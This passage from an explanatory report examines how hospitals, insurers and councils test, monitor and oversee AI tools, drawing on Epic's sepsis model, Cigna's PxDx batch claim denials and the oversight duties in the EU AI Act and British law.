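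Singh attributed Epic's better figures to a different definition of sepsis, not to an error in its analysis, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained on that definition learns to predict when staff will recognise sepsis, and does not learn from the cases they overlook.

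University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later research in which the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture. A nurse who has sent off a blood culture already suspects an infection, so she gains little from a later alert.

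### What Epic answered and changed

Epic disputed the 2021 study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's statement that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning a hospital would do first. Epic said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases, but nurses and attending physicians should have a higher one. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

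A higher threshold would have spared nurses many false alerts, but the model was already missing two thirds of cases and would have missed more. Nor could a higher threshold have improved the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, because some of them might have got antibiotics sooner. A hospital could reasonably decide that this was worth 37 other alerts per patient, but it would need to know that number first.

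There is also evidence that hospitals got some benefit from the model. Epic cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its use with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, a trial in the emergency department ended early and the hospital turned the warnings on for everyone. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the director credited "people, process and technology working in concert". As with the deterioration alert at Stanford, an organised response can help patients even when the score that triggers it is mediocre.

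Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It had started work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper can't have been the original reason. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now train the model on their own patients' records.

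*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were fair. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

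False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the hospital. The threshold needed to catch that share also varied widely: it was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, its nurses would have received fewer alerts without knowing how many patients with sepsis were being missed.

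According to Epic, 95 organisations were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first. A regulator might have withdrawn or at least restricted a medicine with the first version's record, but each hospital has to find out about the newer sepsis model and do the work of switching. Some may have sensible reasons to wait, since training the new version takes staff and a large set of past cases.

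The sepsis model was an unusually bad case. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled outside tests of Epic's models and compared them with the company's own AUROCs:

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Pooled outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
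| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

When others tested the Stanford nurse's deterioration score, it did about as well as Epic had said it would. She could not have known which of the five figures to believe. The pooled figures also hide large differences between places. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUROCs for the first sepsis model range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

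### Testing a tool on local cases

Local validation means testing a tool on the deployer's own cases. A hospital, for example, first decides what counts as a right answer, then runs the tool on past patients whose records were not used to build it. It compares the outputs with what happened to those patients, chooses a threshold its staff can cope with, and repeats the comparison for groups of patients who might fare worse. Practitioners can help decide which errors are serious.

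However, a test on old records can make a tool look more accurate than it would be in use. For example, a laboratory result may be recorded under the time when a nurse took the sample, even though nobody saw the result until two hours later, so the test gives the tool the result too early. A silent trial avoids this by running the tool on live cases without showing its outputs to practitioners.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a test of Epic's second sepsis model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. Staff matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' own records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult in hospital every 15 minutes, and the record system stored the scores where clinicians did not see them. The researchers did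 not change the model's version or settings during the test, so that the results would apply to a single product.

They then compared the scores with the outcomes of 198,494 encounters. They used computer queries to identify the cases of sepsis, and read 35 patients' records to confirm that the queries worked. They also checked the results week by week and found no sign that performance was slipping.

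The choice of definition greatly affected both the case count and the measured performance. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases in these encounters and an AUROC of 0.89, while a definition based on Medicare's quality measure gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. A hospital that compared its result with another's without checking the definitions could easily pick the worse tool.

For Sepsis-3, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases, with a median of 3.4 hours' warning. About 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess nearly nine patients for each case. More than two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75, which is more relevant to a ward nurse than the 0.89.

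A silent trial cannot show how nurses will respond to an alert, and it delays any benefit for months. It can also become impossible once staff depend on a tool. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently, but their hospitals were already using the alerts to care for patients. Instead, they ran the old version in the background after the new one replaced it.

### Monitoring after launch

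Monitoring is harder than testing because practitioners now act on the outputs. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help to classify the patient as having sepsis, so the response to an alert can make it look correct. An alert can also look wrong if early treatment stops the patient from deteriorating. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for the first problem by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced. They found no significant change, which is reassuring but doesn't rule the problem out.

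A hospital could withhold alerts for a small random group of patients and compare them with the rest. This would show most clearly whether the alerts help, but staff who believe in them may refuse. Counting alerts per week and looking for missing inputs is much easier. These checks would not measure accuracy, but a sudden change in the results might have led somebody to the altered troponin test in Reinmund and colleagues' study.

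For tools that write text, the simplest check is to take a random sample of outputs and compare each with its source. Suppose that 5% of a tool's summaries are seriously wrong. The chance that any one summary is acceptable is 0.95, and the chance that 60 random summaries all are is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6%. A reviewer who checks 60 will therefore come across at least one serious error with about 95% probability. If only 1% are seriously wrong, she needs about 300, and if 0.1% are, about 3,000. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the error rate.)

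If the reviewer finds no serious errors in 60 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. If she finds one, it could be from under 0.1% to about 9%. Sixty summaries are enough to reveal a serious problem with a tool, but not to tell social workers how often to expect it.

These figures assume that the cases are chosen at random and that the reviewer recognises every error. If she notices only half of them, she needs about 120 cases instead of 60. Rare situations need separate samples. Only four of the 200 meetings in the invented Fernhill notice had an interpreter, so a random sample of 300 from the same council would contain about six, and a tool that failed badly with interpreters could easily pass. The council would have to check 60 interpreted meetings separately.

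Checking whether an update has made a tool worse takes even more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 5% to 10%, a council would need to review about 435 summaries from each version. If each recording lasts half an hour, checking both sets would take more than 400 hours of listening. Few councils will do this several times a year, so they have a strong reason to ask vendors for fewer updates and for time to test each one before it replaces the old version.

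### Which hospitals test their tools

Most American hospitals say they test at least their predictive tools. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning, 70.7% evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models in 2024, up from 62.6% the year before. The share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored models after introducing them.

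These are hospitals' own reports, in which a quick look at 50 charts may count the same as Mass General Brigham's six months of work. They also probably leave out much of what nurses now use, because the 2024 survey described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* asked about local testing only for predictive AI. A year later, 77% of hospitals were using generative AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). In that survey, 73% of hospitals used AI to document clinical encounters and 33% used it to summarise charts for nurse handovers. The paper does not report how many had tested those drafts and summaries.

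Poorer and smaller hospitals are less likely to test AI tools. Paige Nong and colleagues found in a 2025 study that hospitals evaluated predictive tools locally more often if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. Staff who can build a model can usually test one too. But Richwine and colleagues found that, after allowing for other differences, hospitals in a larger system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have developed their own predictive AI.

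A small hospital may lack the patients as well as the analysts to check a tool itself. If it has 40 cases of sepsis in a year and its model catches 24 of them, the true share the model catches could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Mass General Brigham's silent trial included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, with a combined 102 cases under the Sepsis-3 definition in nearly six months. Both hospitals got a proper test because they belonged to a large group with the staff to run one.

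Independent hospitals and councils could pool their cases in the same way, or a public body could do the testing for all of them. British councils need this more than most, since their evaluations of note-taking tools have concentrated on the time saved. A shared test would catch a thoroughly bad product before dozens of buyers signed contracts. Each buyer would still have to work out the right threshold locally, as Michigan's 14 and Emory's 37 show.

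### Outside auditors

An auditor's findings depend on what the vendor and the deployer, such as a hospital, let her see. With only an ordinary user's login, she can submit invented cases and look for odd answers, but she cannot find out how often such answers harm real patients. With the vendor's records, she can see which tests it ran and which results it left out of its brochure. With the hospital's data, she can count the cases the tool missed. The Michigan researchers had access to their hospital's data because they worked there.

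Their hospital also funded the work by providing its staff's time. Commercial auditors need a client, and a vendor that hires one can usually choose the questions and decide whether to release the report. Drug companies also pay for most trials of their own products, but this is less of a problem because the regulator sets the requirements and can demand the full results.

A New York City law requires any employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year and to publish a summary. The employer pays the auditor and decides for itself whether its software falls under the law. When researchers looked through employers' websites in 2024, they found few audits. Some employers may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell whether they did.

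Practitioners may never hear about a published audit. Allegheny County put its evaluations online, but its screeners still had to guess how the score worked. For almost no extra cost, a hospital that pays for an audit could have the auditor write two sentences for the notice that staff read.

### Incident reporting

Audits and samples tend to find the errors that someone thought to look for. Practitioners come across other errors, such as a summary that merges two patients with the same surname, and a reporting system lets people elsewhere learn from what they found.

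American aviation has a good model for collecting practitioners' reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which neither employs nor licenses them, and NASA removes names before adding the reports to a database that anyone can search. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional mistakes that they report promptly. A nurse needs similar protection, because to report that an AI draft omitted an allergy, she may have to admit that she signed it.

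Existing reporting systems for medical products cover only some AI tools. American manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, nurses can report them voluntarily, and the FDA publishes the reports. Those duties do not apply to software that is exempt from device regulation. The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but a missing sentence in a case note will rarely qualify. If practitioners report such errors at all, most reports will go to the hospital, the council or the vendor.

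A hospital cannot calculate a tool's error rate from staff reports, because staff don't report omissions they haven't noticed, and busy wards report less than quiet ones. A fall in reports after an update may mean that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped reporting problems. The hospital can find out which by checking a random sample of the new version's outputs. It can also use the reports to choose what else to sample. If three nurses on different wards say that summaries leave out drug allergies, the hospital should next check the charts of 60 patients with drug allergies.

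## What makes a practitioner's oversight more than a formality?

A hospital that samples 60 charts can learn that its AI summaries often leave out drug allergies, but the nurse who signs the next summary still has to notice if an allergy is missing. Hospitals, vendors and legislators often treat her as the last safeguard. Her signature looks the same whether she compared the summary with the chart or clicked "accept" to clear her screen, so it is weak evidence that she checked.

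### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. She must have the power to change the system's behaviour or its effects. She must know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She must have the self-control to decide on that action and carry it out. She must also have fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk and isn't pursuing a conflicting aim.

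The nurse could fail to correct the summary because the software won't let her edit it, or because she has no access to the pharmacy record that lists the allergy. She might be too tired at the end of a double shift to take in what she reads. Or she might see that the allergy is missing and sign anyway because the ward needs the bed.

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which seem to give a person influence but make no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An override that the next department routinely ignores would be another example. They also hold that an overseer needs only enough knowledge for her purpose. On this view, someone can oversee a tool she cannot inspect, as the radiologists did when they investigated unexplained marks on CT scans.

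Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if she has power, knowledge and self-control. If a hospital denies a practitioner one of these, her oversight is not effective, and the hospital loses its grounds for holding her responsible when something goes wrong.

In their preprint *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on these conditions but pay more attention to the organisation around the overseer. They argue that somebody has to assign people to oversight and train them. They also divide oversight into layers. A radiologist corrects one report in real time, a developer watches results over many cases and retrains the model, and a compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. A practitioner normally works only in the real-time layer. She cannot see from her own cases that a model is slowly getting worse, and if she does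 suspect it, she needs someone in another layer who will act.

When two people share oversight of a system, each might leave the checking to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system that two people formally oversaw. The same could easily happen in a hospital where a nurse and a doctor both sign a discharge summary.

They also distinguish three things that oversight can achieve. A person may take over when the system fails, catch its individual errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either would alone. The third is by far the hardest, since the reviewer must also avoid reversing correct outputs. A rule that only requires a human to review outputs doesn't specify which of the three is required.

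### Time, information, authority and freedom from penalty

An employer can turn these conditions into four tests, and can answer most of them from records it already has.

| Test | Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Can one person properly check all the outputs she has to approve? | Logged review times, compared with how long a careful check takes |
| Information | Can she see evidence that did not come from the tool? | Whether reviewers open the chart, scan or recording before they sign |
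| Authority | Does her override take effect, and can she get the tool paused? | What happened after the last 20 overrides and complaints |
| Freedom from penalty | Does it cost her more to disagree than to agree? | Extra forms, managers' questions and the measures in her performance review |

Oversight is more than a formality only if practitioners have time to check what they approve. If a proper check takes four minutes and a nurse has 30 drafts to approve in a shift, she needs two hours. If she can spare only 20 minutes, she can check five and would be signing the other 25 without a proper check. The hospital would do better to choose five drafts likely to contain serious errors for her to check and stop asking her to vouch for the rest. Sterz and colleagues likewise suggest that software could preselect the outputs that most need a person's attention.

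Penalties for overriding a tool are harder to spot because they may be small. Sterz and colleagues note that having to explain decisions can make a person more attentive, but that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may follow an output she doubts. A hospital that wants reasons for overrides could also ask for them after a random sample of acceptances. Agreeing would then no longer be a sure way to avoid paperwork, and the hospital would learn why people accept bad outputs.

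A conflict between two parts of a job can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who uses AI to pick the best job candidates and must also make sure it is fair. Similarly, a charge nurse might have to free beds by noon and also check the software that predicts which patients are ready to go home. The hospital could assign the checking to someone it doesn't judge by the number of free beds.

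*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops with potential users, adds that people may be more likely to have the right intentions if oversight feels meaningful and satisfying. That is plausible, but better work design would not help much if the employer still rewarded speed.

### Cigna's batch denials

Claim review at the American health insurer Cigna is an extreme case of review without time or information. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software compared claims with Cigna's list of the tests and treatments it would pay for with particular diagnoses, and flagged the mismatches. Doctors employed by Cigna to review claims then rejected the flagged claims in batches with an electronic signature.

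Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing each of those for five minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours, roughly what 30 full-time doctors work in that time.

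The medical directors did not deal with patients, but their position resembled that of a nurse approving drafts. They failed the information test as well as the time test, since former employees said they did not open patients' files. It is unclear how much authority they had to approve a claim the software had flagged. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica did not report that Cigna punished slow doctors, but a doctor who opened the files would have fallen far behind her colleagues.

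PxDx matched claims against a list that any doctor could have read, so none of this had to do with opaque technology. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A tool can be open to inspection and still get no oversight if the reviewer has only a second per case.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for one patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, although the test had confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, but he probably couldn't have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials, so its doctors would have learned of few errors of this kind.

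Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it reviewed claims only after treatment, so nobody went without care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said reviewing each rejection manually would require many more medical directors and raise the cost of medicine. This is a reasonable argument for automating decisions about cheap tests, but it does not justify putting a doctor's signature on the letters.

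### What the courts have decided about Cigna

Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 said their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept that promise because its doctors were the ones using the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the plans in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that it conflicted with the plans' plain language because it would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

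Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let claims proceed for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. He dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients also lost their claims about Cigna's PxDx algorithm because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used PxDx on their bills, and they had no evidence that it had.

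Judges generally assume that the allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so Drozd did not find that Cigna had done what the patients alleged. Cigna denies breaking the law. By August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and another class action about PxDx was under way in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the California patients asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the two sides' proposed schedule, they would argue about this request until March 2027.

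The 2025 ruling interprets what Cigna's plans promised and does not set a general standard for human review, but it suggests that an organisation that promises a professional's decision needs more than the professional's signature. A hospital that tells patients "a clinician reviews every summary" might want to check how long the reviews take.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems and divides that duty between the provider, which is usually the developer, and the deployer. High-risk systems include many medical devices that use AI, as well as tools for deciding who gets public benefits, prioritising emergency patients or grading students. A tool that only transcribes and summarises meetings probably would not count as high-risk.

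Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely.

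Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it may pose a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A nurse who reports a dangerous fault could cite these duties when she asks her hospital to pause the system.

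Before introducing a high-risk system at work, an employer must also inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be "subject to" it. A nurse whose employer uses AI to evaluate her performance is clearly subject to the system. It is less clear that she is subject to a risk score she uses on patients, so this rule may not entitle her to hear about the tools she is supposed to oversee. The training that Article 26 requires is a better guarantee, at least for the people the hospital names as overseers.

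Of the four tests, the Act best covers information and authority. It covers time only indirectly, through the requirement for support, though a regulator could reasonably say that someone with 1.2 seconds per case lacks support. The Act does not directly address penalties for overriding a system, so an employer could provide a well-designed override button and still mark down everyone who used it. Its duty on automation bias is also modest, since flawed advice has misled even physicians with AI training.

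Article 4 covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way, and isn't limited to high-risk systems. From February 2025, it originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Commission proposed to remove this duty from companies and have governments encourage training instead. The amendment that the EU adopted in 2026 weakened the duty, so employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. The stricter training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains, but a social worker who uses a note-taking tool now has less legal support if her council offers her no training.

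The amendment also postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits decisions and emergency triage. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need outside approval under other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private hospital could therefore buy a risk score in early 2028 and use it for years without any duty under Article 14. Vendors will have a reason to argue that their updates are not significant.

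### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

British law has no equivalent of Article 14, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the data protection rules on automated decisions. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

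The Act does not fully define "meaningful". Organisations must consider, among other things, how far a decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has long said in its guidance that reviewers must not apply a system's recommendation as a matter of routine. They must weigh it, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

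A 1.2-second review would almost certainly fail this standard. In Britain, the decision would then count as automated, and the person affected could demand a proper review. Under the EU's AI Act, if the system were high-risk, the deployer would have to organise adequate oversight from the start, whether or not anyone complained. The EU's data protection rules on automated decisions can also apply, even where a person makes the final choice. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

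The British approach gives employers an incentive to exaggerate how much their staff contribute to decisions. If a council says that its caseworkers are meaningfully involved, a client loses the safeguards for automated decisions, so she can lose her right under those safeguards to contest a result that a caseworker approved in a hurry. The law also gives caseworkers no right to time, training or protection. A regulator could check the council's claim by asking for review times and a sample of cases in which staff overruled the tool.

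### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) argued that such policies can do harm. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which limited decisions made by software alone or required people to keep their discretion.

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight let governments use algorithms in sensitive decisions on the assumption that a person will catch the errors. But experiments show that people often follow wrong outputs and override correct ones, sometimes in ways that add new biases, and neither explanations nor training has reliably fixed this. Green concludes that the policies permit risky tools by relying on a safeguard that often doesn't work. They also help to legitimise these tools, because an agency can answer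 criticism by pointing to the person in charge. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame that should fall on those who chose the tool.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all for a given decision and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives should then be able to review this justification and reject it. If research showed that caseworkers could not catch a tool's errors, the agency would have to find another safeguard or do without the tool.

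Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. People have caught automated systems' errors in some studies, and researchers have learned which conditions help. In one promising design, the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, this made the joint decisions of person and software more accurate. It also saves the person's attention for uncertain cases, though she would never see the cases in which the software's only answer is wrong.

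The child-protection trial in which teams used a risk score alongside their own knowledge of the allegation is another case in which oversight worked. It also supports Green's demand for evidence, because the agency and the researchers learned that the arrangement worked by testing it with the staff who would use it, and nobody could have inferred that from a policy document.

A more practical objection is that Green's test might keep useful tools from people who need them. A small council cannot run a trial with thousands of children, and its staff may make better decisions with an imperfect tool than they do now. One answer is to match the evidence to the stakes. For a benefits chatbot, a council could give 20 caseworkers a set of old questions with the chatbot's answers, some of them wrong, and count how many errors they caught and how many correct answers they rejected. This would take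 a few days, and several councils could share the result.

Green and his critics disagree less than it may seem, because he does not want to remove people from decisions. Gaube and colleagues cite him when they warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and they ask for better ways to measure whether oversight works. The main disagreement is over tools for which nobody has such measurements yet. The EU's rules will allow an organisation to use a high-risk tool if the provider and the deployer have taken the required measures, whereas Green would require the organisation to show first that its overseers can do the job. Requiring this evidence first is safer where a mistake could lead to someone losing a home or a child.

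### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the blame for a failure falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of a plane that the autopilot normally flew at that height. Elish argues that accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, which she does not deny, and gave too little weight to how automation had shaped their skills and their understanding of what was happening.

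After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company, but the employee who was supposed to watch the road later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been distracted. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the complacency that such a job tends to produce.

The conditions for responsibility that Sterz and colleagues set out help to separate fair blame from a crumple zone, where a practitioner is blamed for failures she had little control over. A nurse who had the chart open and ten minutes to spare, but approved a summary without reading it, deserves some criticism. If she had 30 drafts to approve in 20 minutes, the responsibility belongs mostly to whoever set that workload. British social workers who take full responsibility for AI notes without training or figures on errors fall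 between these cases, because they can correct mistakes about things they remember but may not know where to look for others.

### Liability for following or overriding a tool

Courts have decided few cases about AI in care, so lawyers can tell practitioners only a little about their legal risk. American courts generally judge malpractice by whether the clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have. In 2019 Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out that this makes standard care the safest choice. A doctor who harms a patient by following a tool's unusual advice may be liable, while one who rejects the advice and gives standard treatment usually will not be, even if the tool was right. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, though this could change if following certain tools becomes standard care.

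Experiments with the public suggest that jurors may judge somewhat differently. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked Americans to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. People were more lenient if he had accepted a tool's advice to give standard care than if he had rejected it. When the tool recommended non-standard care, rejecting its advice did not bring him similar leniency.

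In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI tool had flagged it. The effect shrank when the jurors learned how often the tool was wrong. So a hospital's error rates for a tool could help a nurse in court as well as when caring for patients. But the jurors were judging imagined cases, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury.

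Injured patients may also be able to claim from the company that made the tool. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective AI will not have to prove that its maker was negligent. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a faulty dosing tool could use it, but a client who lost benefits because of a chatbot's mistake could not, because it excludes purely financial losses. The directive does not stop a patient from also suing the hospital, or a professional regulator from investigating the nurse.

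### Evidence that employers penalise overrides

An employer can affect a practitioner's career much sooner than a court can. One reported example is naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that predicted how long patients would need rehabilitation. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days its algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, the margin was less than five hours, so an employee could hardly use her own judgment and still meet the target.

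CalMatters' July 2026 article *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* describes pressure on Kaiser Permanente nurses to keep patients' calls short. Seven current and former nurses who answered these calls said that managers routinely criticised nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on one, and that call times fed into monthly performance scores. One nurse stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, knowing that it would spoil her average for weeks. Nurses also said that software predicted each day whether they were being unproductive. In 2024 Kaiser tested AI that rated their empathy and tone of voice, and one nurse said that it "would grade us wrong all the time."

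Kaiser denies using average call times to assess performance and says people review the results of its tools. CalMatters found no patient complaints about call times in state records, and a union steward said she had not seen Kaiser fire anyone for long calls. None of the seven accounts describes a penalty for overriding an AI recommendation. If the accounts are accurate, though, they matter for the time test, because a nurse who expects criticism after 15 minutes will be reluctant to spend five minutes questioning what her screen suggests.

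The Black Book poll addresses overrides directly, and only 38% of its 202 nurses felt safe overriding AI. TechTarget reports that 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, 51% said that data from AI fed into performance reviews or coaching, and 33% were less willing to report a near miss. The poll is weak evidence, though, because TechTarget does not explain how the market-research firm chose the nurses. Even with a random sample of that size, the 38% could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction. The poll also recorded how nurses felt, not how often anyone had punished them. But fear alone can stop an override, and Sterz and colleagues expected extra paperwork of this kind to discourage one.

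### California's bill to protect clinicians

In 2026, California's legislature tried to address this fear with AB 2575, a bill that would have protected doctors and nurses from retaliation for overriding automated recommendations. The bill also addressed who is responsible when they do not override them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he commended its goals and urged legislators to return to them. Unions otherwise got most of what they wanted on AI that day, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026).

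California's AB 1979, which Governor Newsom signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), health facilities will have to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to exercise independent professional judgment when AI informs care. They also may not use AI to independently perform clinical tasks that the law reserves for licensed staff.

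The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it because its definition of AI was too broad. The Chinese-language World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, relaying the Mercury News, later described the state's hospital association as neutral. It also reported that neither the bill's author nor the union gave an example of a current practice that the law would forbid. Kaiser told the newspaper that its clinicians, not its technology, make decisions about care.

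AB 1979 might still help a nurse whose hospital punishes her for overriding the AI, since she could argue that the punishment fails to preserve her judgment. But Sheppard describes enforcement through professional licensing boards, which would not get her job back.

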